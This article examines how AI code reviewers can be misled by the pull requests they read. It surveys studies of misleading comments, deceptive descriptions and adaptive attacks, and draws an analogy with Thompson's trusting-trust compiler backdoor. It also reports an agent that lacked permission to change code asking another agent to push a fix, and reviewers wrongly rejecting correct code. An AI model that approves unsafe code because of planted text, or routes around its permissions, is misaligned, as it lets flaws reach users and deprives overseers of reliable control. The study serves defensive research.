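# Can AI code reviewers be subverted by the code they review, and how could an organisation tell?

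## What an AI code reviewer reads and how its verdict can go wrong

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. An AI code reviewer is a language model, with instructions and tools, that reads the code and returns findings and a verdict on whether the code is safe to accept. The code's author may want it accepted, and because the model takes in the code as text, the author has some influence over the verdict.

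Compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run, can have a similar problem. In a trusting-trust attack, a corrupted compiler inserts malicious code into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, and the source code shows no trace of this. Existing defences against this attack may help organisations check AI reviewers. Organisations could also get a second opinion from a different model, run tests with planted faults, or use evidence that anyone can check without trusting the reviewer.

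### The path of one change

Suppose a programmer at a public library rewrites the forty lines of code that calculate fines for overdue books. The programmer submits the work as a pull request, which bundles the edited lines with a title, a description and a discussion thread. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional review that follows. The reviewer gathers background on the change, checks its logic, style and risks, and leaves comments. The programmer revises the code, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer is satisfied and someone merges the change into the main copy of the program.

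The edited lines are only a small part of what an AI code reviewer reads before it comments. Copilot, the reviewer sold by the code-hosting site GitHub, is a well-documented case. It explores the rest of the repository (the project's files), reads linked issues and earlier pull requests, and can carry what it has learned from one review into the next, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (March 2026). Since June, Copilot has also used relevant instructions from a file named AGENTS.md, if the repository has one, when it writes its feedback (GitHub, 2026). Since September, it has run a broader set of command-line tools to check the code, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). The model reads the output of those tools as additional text.

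For the library's change, the model might read the fines code, the calendar module it depends on, a borrower's two-year-old complaint in the issue tracker, the house style rules and the output of a test run. Many people wrote this material, and some may be strangers to the library, since many public projects let anyone open an issue. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, classifies all such content as untrusted input, along with error messages, release notes of outside packages and any web page the model fetches.

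The reviewer's output is much shorter. Copilot averages about five comments per review, and in 29% of reviews it makes none. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that sends several agents (copies of a model that work with some autonomy) to look for bugs in parallel. The agents verify the bugs to filter out false alarms, rank the rest by severity, and post one overview comment plus notes on particular lines. The verification step does not look for bugs that no agent reported.

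Organisations differ in whether they let an AI reviewer approve or merge code. Anthropic's product does not approve pull requests, a decision the company calls "still a human call". Copilot does not approve them by default, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting that lets its approval count toward the number a project requires before merging. If the author then pushes new commits (further edits), the approval lapses, as a human one would. Anthropic gives AI more authority internally, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The company sorts its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some of it. Elsewhere, its model Claude both reviews and merges, and people inspect a sample of the approvals weighted toward the riskier ones. Clinton also cites the software company Intercom,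 which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. OWASP advises developers not to treat AI approval as a substitute for human review.

Requiring final human approval helps less than one might expect. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked developers at a large multinational software company how they respond to AI-written review comments. Of those who answered, 89% check whether the comments are valid, and 57% use them to understand the change or to decide where to look. But a false approval, meaning a verdict of "safe" on unsafe code, leaves no comment on the problem for developers to check, and those who look where the comments point will be looking elsewhere.

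### How much now rests on AI review

AI code review is common as of late 2026. In Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. By GitHub's count, Copilot did more than one in five of the code reviews on its site in March, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it on every pull request. New products keep arriving. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents in the last week of November.

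AI systems often write the code that AI reviewers check. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests that AI products had both written and reviewed, or 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests they could identify. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of them. These counts are lower bounds, because the method detects only systems that leave a recognisable signature. Same-product reviews rose from 40 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A vendor of AI review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

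The reason for all this is the volume of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and the number of significant lines per human-submitted change rose 106%. Review has not sped up to match. One software architect interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) estimated that manual review takes three to four times as long as generating the code with AI. In the larger survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of the developers who answered on this point find it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, while 22% find it easier. Similarly, 47% say that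 they more often review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% say less often.

AI review has not obviously relieved the pressure. Newman and colleagues found that people who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up, perhaps because overloaded people are more likely to use it. Some people have almost stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In an organisation that works this way, the AI reviewer's verdict may be the only assessment a given line of code gets before it runs.

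### Instructions and evidence in one stream

Before the model reviews the library's change, the software around it assembles a prompt. The prompt starts with the vendor's instructions ("look for bugs, report only serious ones"), followed by the project's instructions, the change and the neighbouring files. The software adds the output of tools as the review proceeds. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its review by predicting one token at a time. Labels can mark where each part of the sequence came from, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat the parts differently.

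Older computer systems had the same flaw, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s the phone companies moved the signals to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Similarly, a programmer can send a database a command and user input separately, and the database will never run the input as a command.

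Prompt injection is a weakness in which a language model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction or as authoritative. It has no complete fix so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing it with SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, misleads people into expecting one. Developers can train a model to prioritise its real instructions, and they can mark outside text as data. These measures make an attack harder, but the technology does not inherently separate instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that a careful programmer can eliminate SQL injection.

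Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's numerical representation of each token according to its role, so the same word is represented differently in instructions and in data. This is a research design, and its developers tested it on models they had trained for the purpose. The wider problem of prompt injection was still unsolved as of June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quotes the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel calling it an "unresolved problem".

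Code review would be difficult even for a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The instruction file in a project's repository contains legitimate instructions for the model, but a pull request can propose edits to that file, so it can also be part of what the model has to review. A good reviewer also has to use code comments, because they record what the code is supposed to do. If a comment is false and the model believes it, the verdict can be wrong even though the model followed no instruction in the code. A firm boundary between instructions and data would stop planted instructions from changing the verdict, but it would not prevent errors caused by false comments.

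### Four failures behind the same approval

If the AI reviewer has approved the library's change, at least four things could be wrong, and the approval would look the same in each case.

The new code may charge borrowers twice for 29 February, and the reviewer may have missed this. An honest miss is a defect that the reviewer fails to find even though nobody wrote anything to mislead it. Such misses are common, and they often happen because the reviewer lacks context. Newman and colleagues interviewed developers, who said that AI tools overlook important context more often in old or very large codebases, both when writing code and when reviewing it. One developer works in a repository of more than 22,000 projects, where the model may never open the file that contains a relevant convention.

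Or the reviewer may have been able to catch the leap-year fault, but something else in the material changed its verdict. David C gives an example from recruitment. An employer asks a model to score applicants' CVs, one CV contains a sentence addressed to the model, and the model recommends an interview that the applicant's record would not have earned. In code review, subversion means that the reviewed material changes the reviewer's verdict or behaviour by some means other than the real merits of the code. A missed fault is a case of subversion, rather than an honest mistake, if the model would have reported the fault when given the same working code without the extra material. Readers can't tell which happened from the approval alone, and it takes experiments to measure how often subversion happens.

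A reviewer can also judge the code correctly and still do harm elsewhere. Suppose the library lets its reviewer edit the issue tracker so that it can link related reports. Something in the pull request leads the reviewer to close an unrelated ticket about opening hours, even though the fines code is sound and the verdict on it is correct. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it holds permissions that the outsider lacks and uses them on the outsider's behalf. OWASP warns that review bots often run with access to an organisation's passwords and keys, so the harm can be much worse than a closed ticket.

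Restricting an agent's permissions does not always contain it. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that did have permission and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. Clinton mentions no outside manipulation, and the agent was apparently trying to do its job, but a manipulated agent could do the same.

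The last kind of failure also affects later reviews. Suppose the pull request also adds a line to the project's instruction file asking for all review comments in French. If the reviewer approves the change and someone merges it, every author on the project will get comments in French, including those who never saw the change. If the reviewer keeps a memory between reviews, a similar change could persist there too. Because edits to instruction files can have lasting effects, OWASP treats these files as security-critical and recommends explicit approval for every edit. Of the failures described here, this one most resembles the corrupted compiler, which passes its corruption on to its successors.

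If an organisation judges its reviewer by the share of known bugs it catches, it can't tell bugs the reviewer simply missed from bugs it was swayed into approving. This measure may also fail to reveal the closed ticket or the altered instructions at all, because the verdict on the change can be correct in both cases.

Records help detect some of these failures. According to Clinton, Anthropic logs every automated approval, tool call and message between agents. Such a log would show the closed ticket whatever the model wrote about it, and the project's version history would show the line added to the instruction file. A swayed verdict is harder to trace because the logged reasons for the approval come from the model whose judgement is in doubt. A model that has accepted a false claim can give a fluent, sincere-looking account of why the code is safe. What evidence would show that the reviewed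 material did not sway an approval, that the reviewer used its tools and credentials only for the review, and that nothing it read earlier had already altered the reviewer's behaviour?

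## How often misleading code changes a reviewer's verdict

Experimenters measure subversion by comparing a reviewer's verdicts on the same working code with and without misleading material. They need this baseline because reviewers also make many mistakes on ordinary code.

### Errors without an adversary

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct code and how often they accept buggy code. They gave five models short Python programs, each with a written description of what it should do. Every task had a correct version and a version with a known bug, and the models had to judge them without running any code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program.

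The models rejected between 22.5% and 91.9% of the correct programs and approved between 0% and 40% of the buggy ones, depending on the model, the prompt and the set of tasks. They were usually stricter when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 73.2% when also asked to explain and fix the code. The share of buggy programs it approved fell from 2.4% to zero. Jin and Chen call the tendency to reject correct code overcorrection. In almost half of the false rejections, the model's explanation wrongly cited a logic error, and in another 14% it added a requirement that was not in the task.

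Some of these errors came from the benchmarks. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Farrag discovered that the tests for one set of tasks had never run, and later found defects in 79 "correct" programs that had passed a first audit. With the original labels and scoring, the newer models rejected 14.9% of correct programs under the yes-or-no prompt and 20.3% under the fullest prompt, compared with averages of 41.9% and 60.7% in the original study. With corrected labels, the newer models' rates were 3.7% and 5.9%, and false approvals were about 1% under either prompt. Both the models and their settings changed between the two studies, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from better models.

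Real projects are much harder to review. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 past changes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nobody had tried to hide the vulnerabilities, and each model could read the whole repository, but the models found only between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem.

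Verdicts also vary by chance. Farrag's models answered 3,341 requests twice by accident, and 88 of the verdicts (2.6%) changed. So if an experimenter adds a comment to 100 programs and three verdicts change, the comment may have had no effect.

### A fixed set of misleading comments

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one vulnerability, and prepared up to eight versions of each. The working code was the same in every version, but some versions had no comments, some had accurate or neutral ones, and others had comments meant to hide the flaw. In the main experiment, five commercial and three open models produced 9,366 reviews of these programs. Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adjust them in response to the models' answers.

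The table compares each model's results on code without comments and on the same code with misleading comments. The last two columns show how many programs the model's result changed on.

| Model | Found, no comments | Found, misleading comments | Found, then missed | Missed, then found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
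| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Thornton analysed these changes with McNemar's test, which counts only the programs where the two results differ. If the comments have no effect, each of these programs is equally likely to have changed in either direction. For DeepSeek Chat, one program changed for the worse and five for the better. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of any effect. No other model's result came closer to statistical significance. Across all eight models, 48 flaws went from found to missed and 53 went from missed to found, so there is no sign that the comments lowered detection overall.

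The experiment makes a very large effect unlikely, but it could have missed a moderate effect on a particular model. Thornton treats a loss of five percentage points as the threshold for practical importance. But if a model had stopped detecting five flaws and had not started detecting any others, the test would have given a p-value of 0.06, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. For Llama, the numbers in the table give a 95% interval from roughly 8 points better to 10 points worse.

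The comments may also have hidden particular flaws without changing the average, and an attacker needs only one such flaw to get through. With misleading comments present, the commercial models missed 14 flaws that they had found without the comments. Three of the five models missed the same flaw, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Thornton also tested defences. An instruction not to trust comments reduced those 14 new misses to 4, while one to follow a set review method reduced them only to 10. The most successful automated defence used static analysis, in which a conventional tool searches code for known kinds of flaw without running it. With the tool's warnings, the models found 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed before, and detection rose to 96.9%. Reviewing the code both with and without comments and combining the findings recovered 20 of the 57. Scanning the comments for suspicious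 patterns and warning the model recovered none.

The static-analysis result probably overstates how well the method works, because Thornton had checked that such tools could detect every flaw in the set. Combining two sets of findings would also tend to increase false alarms, which Thornton did not measure.

Thornton and Cloudflare disagree about whether to remove comments before review. Thornton advises against it, because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when comments were removed. But the model also scored 89% on code that never had comments, and Thornton's own test found no significant difference between 93% and 89%, so the evidence that removing comments does harm is weak. Cloudflare recommends removing them. In its study *Adversarial deception* (2026), which covered seven models and 18,400 calls, misleading comments lowered detection for some models and raised it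 for others.

### Reviewers facing a dishonest author

In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) gave the adversary control of the pull request's description as well as its code. They prepared 150 changes that each put a known vulnerability back into a real project, and paired each change with 15 deceptive descriptions, making 2,250 pull requests. Two inexpensive models reviewed them all, and the researchers discarded the requests that both models rejected, which left 1,062. Eight reviewing agents, whose instructions did not mention security, could then search the repository before they approved or rejected each remaining request.

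Rejection rates varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected about 70% or more of the requests even under the descriptions that worked best against them. Some weaker models rejected fewer than 40%, and one rejected only 10% under one description. Opus 4.7 also remarked on the deception in about a quarter of its reviews, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%.

The benchmark presents the same code under several descriptions, so it can show subversion directly. Melo and colleagues looked at the changes that GLM-5 approved under the description that misled it most, and found that it had rejected more than 80% of them under other descriptions. GLM-5 was evidently able to object to most of this code, so these approvals are hard to explain as simple failures to spot a problem. Some may be due to chance, since each agent reviewed each request only once.

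An organisation cannot use these rejection rates to estimate how often its own reviewer would fail. Every request in the benchmark is malicious, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark also has no versions of the requests with plain, honest descriptions, so it is difficult to say how many approvals the deception caused. Two of the eight agents did poorly partly because they used the same models that had selected the cases. Each remaining request had been wrongly approved by at least one of those two models, so their rejection rates on those first verdicts could not average more than 50%.

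### Why the results differ

Thornton found that misleading comments had little effect, while Melo and colleagues found that some reviewers changed their verdict on identical code when its description changed. Model strength explains part of the difference, since Melo and colleagues' strongest agents resisted most of the misleading descriptions and their weakest did not. But Thornton's three open models were also weak reviewers, and misleading comments had no clear effect on them.

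The tasks also differed. Thornton asked for vulnerabilities in programs of 15 to 60 lines, where the flaw was in plain view. Melo and colleagues asked whether to merge a change into a full project. To decide, a reviewer has to judge whether the author's account of the change is true, and the evidence may be in a file the change does not touch. A reviewer not told to look for security flaws may also be more likely to accept the author's explanation.

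The studies also differ in what they count as success. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the response contained one of a list of keywords. Melo and colleagues counted any rejection as a success, even one for poor style. They also used a stricter measure, which counted only rejections in which the agent explained the security problem. On that measure, Opus 4.7 scored only 30% for one class of memory error, and GPT-5.5 scored 20%.

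A count of blocked pull requests can hide whether a reviewer found the actual flaw. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two reviewers on twelve pull requests with real vulnerabilities, and each reviewer blocked ten. One identified the actual flaw, with evidence from the code, in all ten of its blocks, while the other did so in four. The comparison favoured the first reviewer, which was the researchers' own system and had originally discovered the twelve vulnerabilities. Identifying the flaw matters because if a reviewer blocks the library's change over a badly named variable, the programmer can rename the variable and resubmit the change with the leap-year bug still in it.

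A reviewer that flags everything can also appear hard to mislead. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones. With neutral instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files but also 88% of the repaired ones, some of which may have contained other defects. When it flagged a vulnerable file, its explanation was wrong 46% of the time. Misleading text could make such a reviewer miss the real flaw without changing its score, because the reviewer would still flag the file for some other reason. The commercial models Thornton tested found 89% to 96% of flaws, but without a false-alarm rate we can't tell how selective they were.

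### What a fixed test can show

Thornton found that a fixed set of comments had little effect on average in one experiment. This does not show that reviewers are robust, because robustness depends on the most effective text that an attacker could find. Thornton lists as a limitation that the experiment had no adversary who adapted.

The clearest evidence of subversion in these studies comes from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who tested two review products, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 projects. Fixed attempts to mislead the reviewer were ineffective and sometimes made it more suspicious. When the researchers adapted their attempts to the reviewer's responses, 32 of the 33 vulnerabilities got through. In every affected case, the reviewer detected the vulnerability again when the researchers withheld the author's description, so the products could recognise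 the flaws and the description had changed the verdict.

The same researchers had also measured how the underlying models responded to a fixed false statement that the code was secure. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by only 6.9 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 21.9. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were among the models behind the products that later let 32 vulnerabilities through. A small loss in the fixed test therefore predicted poorly how a model would perform against an adversary who could adapt.

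Repeated attempts explain some of the difference. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of misleading a reviewer. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could make 50 in private would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Real attempts are not independent. Some flaws may be too obvious for any description to hide, which would lower the figure, but an attacker who adapts learns from each failure, which would raise it. The organisation usually gets only one review of the version the attacker finally submits.

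A fixed test gives a fair idea of how a reviewer handles an outdated comment, or misleading text that someone has copied from elsewhere without testing it. It is much less informative about an attacker who can practise on the same product, or on a similar model if the manipulation carries over. The figure of 32 out of 33 comes from a small sample and from models released in 2025, and the researchers could try as often as they needed. It shows what a determined attacker could do to those products, but does not estimate how many ordinary pull requests mislead a reviewer.

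### Evidence on newer models

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested some more recent models differently. They showed each model a C or C++ function along with notes from a static-analysis tool, some true and some fabricated. The fabricated notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared these with true notes about the same operations, so the presence of a note alone could not explain the results.

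One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. With the false assurances, it missed ten functions it had found before and found one it had missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012). Four of seven further models lost between 13 and 19 points. Notes that raised a false alarm never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, apparently because the model searched for the check and found it.

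Liu and Gao summarise the difference in one number, where P is the share of verdicts of each kind:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and measures how far false assurances push verdicts towards "safe". The second uses repaired functions and measures how far false alarms push verdicts towards "vulnerable". If false assurances and false alarms shifted verdicts equally, A would be zero. A averaged 0.16 across the seven further models (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24).

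*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that held the code fixed and varied only the context around it. All eight models were susceptible, and according to Liu and Gao's summary, the context mainly changed how willing they were to flag code at all. A general change in willingness would affect assurances and alarms about equally, so it can't fully explain an A of 0.16. The models also seem to check alarms more carefully than assurances.

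This also helps explain why static analysis worked as a defence for Thornton, who gave the reviewer only the tool's warnings. A false warning may waste some of the reviewer's effort, but that is less harmful than a false assurance, which can lead it to skip the one check it needed to make.

Liu and Gao had little success with instructions telling the model to be careful. Their best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but the gain did not reappear on new data, which is a reason for caution about the improvement Thornton saw from a similar instruction. It worked better to have a second call to the model check each note against the code and then show the reviewer which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did not lower accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain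 was about half as large and not statistically significant. Melo and colleagues recommend a similar separation for pull requests, in which the reviewer first lists the author's claims and then tests each one.

The newest models in Liu and Gao's study include Kimi K3, Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with their reasoning modes turned off. Each received a single function, with no repository to search. Liu and Gao did not test the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 models, and neither did Thornton, Melo and colleagues or Alexopoulos and colleagues.

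Farrag and Yang and colleagues tested models from both families, but without misleading material. Their results show that ordinary vulnerability detection is improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A reviewer that understands code better may also recognise false claims about it more reliably, as Melo and colleagues' strongest agents did. None of these studies measured whether the latest models can resist an adversary who adapts.

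## The trusting-trust attack and its counterpart in AI reviewers

In the experiments so far, the misleading material arrived with the code under review, so an investigator could find it by reading the submission. If something had corrupted the reviewer before it read the pull request, the submission might contain no evidence of it. Security researchers described a similar problem in compilers in 1974, and AI reviewers share some of it.

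### Why a compiler needs an earlier compiler

A compiler turns source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions that few people ever look at. Someone who wants to know what a program does usually reads the source and assumes the executable matches it.

A compiler is a program, so its developers need a compiler to build it. They often write it in the language it translates, as the developers of Unix did with their C compiler. This works because an older version already exists as an executable and can translate the source of the new one. This lets the developers work in their own language and use improvements in one version to help build the next.

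The first version has to come from somewhere else. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023), a blog post by the programmer Russ Cox, gives the example of Go, a language he worked on. Its compiler was a C program up to version 1.4. The developers used that version to compile Go 1.5, then used 1.5 to compile 1.6, and so on.

The newest executable therefore depends on its source code and on every executable before it in the chain. If one of those earlier executables mistranslates something, the newest source code may still look perfect.

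### A backdoor that is missing from the source

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, built an attack that exploits this dependence. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, explains the attack in three stages.

The first is a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Students used to write such programs for fun. Thompson needed one because it can carry any amount of extra material and copy that too.

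The second stage shows how a compiler can contain information that its source code does not. C programmers write the vertical tab character as `\v`, which the compiler has to turn into the number 11. Thompson first writes 11 into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler, which can translate `\v`. He then replaces the 11 in the source with `\v` and uses the new compiler to build that version. The definition is now circular, but it still works because the executable that translates it already contains the number, which no longer appears in the source. Thompson calls this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

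In the third stage, a backdoor persists in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that the Unix login program it compiled would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations into the new executable whenever the compiler compiled its own source. After building this compiler once, he could delete both alterations from the source. From then on, anyone who used the executable to compile the clean source got another corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted login program.

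Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect people from untrusted code. Almost nobody can write every tool from scratch, but the narrower lesson is that you can learn what an executable does from its source code only if you trust whatever translated it. Thompson used a compiler as his example but noted that he could have used any program that handles other programs. An AI code reviewer is such a program, although it produces a verdict instead of an executable.

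### From the Air Force to a working copy

Thompson had read about the possibility in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. It was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974) by Karger and Schell, two US Air Force officers. They studied how an intruder could keep a hidden way into Multics, an operating system that influenced Unix. They called this hidden way in a trap door. Changes made directly to the executables would disappear when someone recompiled the system. A trap door in the PL/I compiler would survive, because the developers had written both the compiler itself and most of the system's core in PL/I. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost about five times as much as their simpler ones, because the intruder would need to know the compiler's detailed design. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the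 cost nominal.

The idea undermined one of their own recommendations. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that they had suggested customers recompile the system from source, and that the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the source for this purpose. To test whether anyone would notice a trap door, they also planted a harmless one in Multics at its development site, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Nobody discovered it until about a year after their original report came out, when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. After Thompson's lecture appeared, they sent him a copy of the report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

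In 2023, Cox asked Thompson for the original code and learned that nobody had asked before. Thompson had finished it by June 1975, and it was 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix system of the period. The unmodified compiler was 10,724 bytes and the backdoored one was 12,918, although both were built from the same clean source. Cox also wrote a working version for the modern Go compiler.

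Thompson had tried the attack on colleagues by getting another Unix group to copy the corrupted compiler. The group noticed that the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself, which Thompson later attributed to a bug. They eventually stopped it from reproducing, apparently without finding out what it was. Their clue was the size of the executable, and reading the source would not have helped them. Diverse double-compiling, the main defence against such attacks, also relies on executables, which it compares.

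### Taking over a tool that nobody tampered with

Thompson had to get a corrupted compiler onto someone's machine. *Beyond Planted Bugs in "Trusting Trust"* (Bratus, Darley and colleagues, 2014) argues that the internet has made this step unnecessary. According to the paper, people can't trust even code they wrote themselves if it accepts arbitrary input from strangers.

Bratus and colleagues begin by observing that when software reads input, the input determines which states the software passes through. The input therefore acts as a program, and the software acts as the machine that runs it. They give the example of a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, such as four digits followed by a slash. The matching software moves from state to state as it reads the text, and each move depends on the character it has just read.

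The developer of a simple matcher can list every state it could enter, but larger software usually has many states that nobody planned. An attacker can look for input that leads to them. Bratus and colleagues call this a "weird machine", an accidental computer inside the software that an outsider can program. Ordinary bugs and features are enough to create one, so nobody has to plant a flaw. Bratus and colleagues mention one attack at a hacking contest that combined six separate bugs.

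In this broad sense even harmless inputs are programs, so we can't use the principle alone to identify which software is in danger. The danger depends on how much an input can make the software do. The library's fines code accepts two dates and returns a sum of money, so a borrower's dates can't make it do much. An input can make an AI reviewer do much more, because the reviewer accepts any text, can write any text in response, and may be able to use tools.

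This matches most of the evidence on AI reviewers more closely than Thompson's attack does. Alexopoulos and colleagues got vulnerabilities past two review products by controlling only what the products read, without altering the products or their models.

Unlike a weird machine, which does something its developers never intended, a language model that acts on text in a pull request is doing what it does with every prompt. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* (2025) describes the vulnerability as "the feature working correctly". This suggests that developers can't remove it by fixing bugs one at a time.

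Bratus and colleagues propose restricting the input instead. Accepting input that can act as an arbitrary program is risky because no general method can determine what such a program will do (Rice's theorem). They recommend input formats simple enough for a regular expression to describe, or only slightly more complex if the data has to contain nested parts. Software can then fully check whether an input is valid before acting on it.

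This remedy won't work for code review, because the material under review is itself a program, usually with an explanation in English. Removing the comments, which Cloudflare recommends and Thornton opposes, makes the input somewhat simpler, but it is still much too complex for the kind of check that Bratus and colleagues have in mind.

They also warn about two programs interpreting the same file differently. On Android phones, one component checked the signature on an app package and another installed the package. Because the two interpreted the package's contents differently, a phone could install content that nobody had signed. Similarly, an AI reviewer approves source code that a compiler then turns into the running program. The compiler ignores comments but the reviewer takes them into account, so the approval rests partly on text that has no effect on the program.

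### Matching the parts

*Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, a lecture at Cambridge (Khachaturov, 2026), contrasts the world Thompson described with the present one, in which probabilistic models replace deterministic compilers and opaque training data replaces auditable source code. The table extends the comparison to a code reviewer. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds.

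| Compiler | AI code reviewer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Its source code | The data and methods used in training | Source code specifies behaviour, while training data only influences it |
| Its executable | The model's weights | Specialists can decode machine instructions much more fully than weights |
| The older compiler that builds it | The training process, which may use an older model's output | Building a compiler takes one translation, while training makes a vast number of small adjustments |
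| The program it translates | The pull request and everything else the model reads | A compiler follows fixed rules about what each part of the text means |
| The new executable | The verdict and comments | An executable can build the next compiler, but a verdict usually builds nothing |

The last row matters most for persistence. Thompson's attack survived because the compiler's output included the next compiler. An AI reviewer normally produces a few comments and an approval, so a manipulated review cannot directly corrupt the next one.

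The analogy is also weak when it comes to inspection. Thompson's backdoor left no trace in the source, but a specialist could have found it in the executable. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a corrupted compiler could also corrupt the specialist's tools. By contrast, an AI system can't at present hide its weights from a defender. This advantage is limited because customers of a commercial reviewer usually have no access to its weights, and those who do have access see a very large collection of numbers. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, considers it infeasible for now to find malicious behaviour by inspecting a model's weights directly.

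An AI reviewer is also less predictable than a compiler. Thompson's compiler corrupted the login program every time, whereas a reviewer's verdict can vary randomly between runs. An attacker therefore can't be certain that text that worked once will work again.

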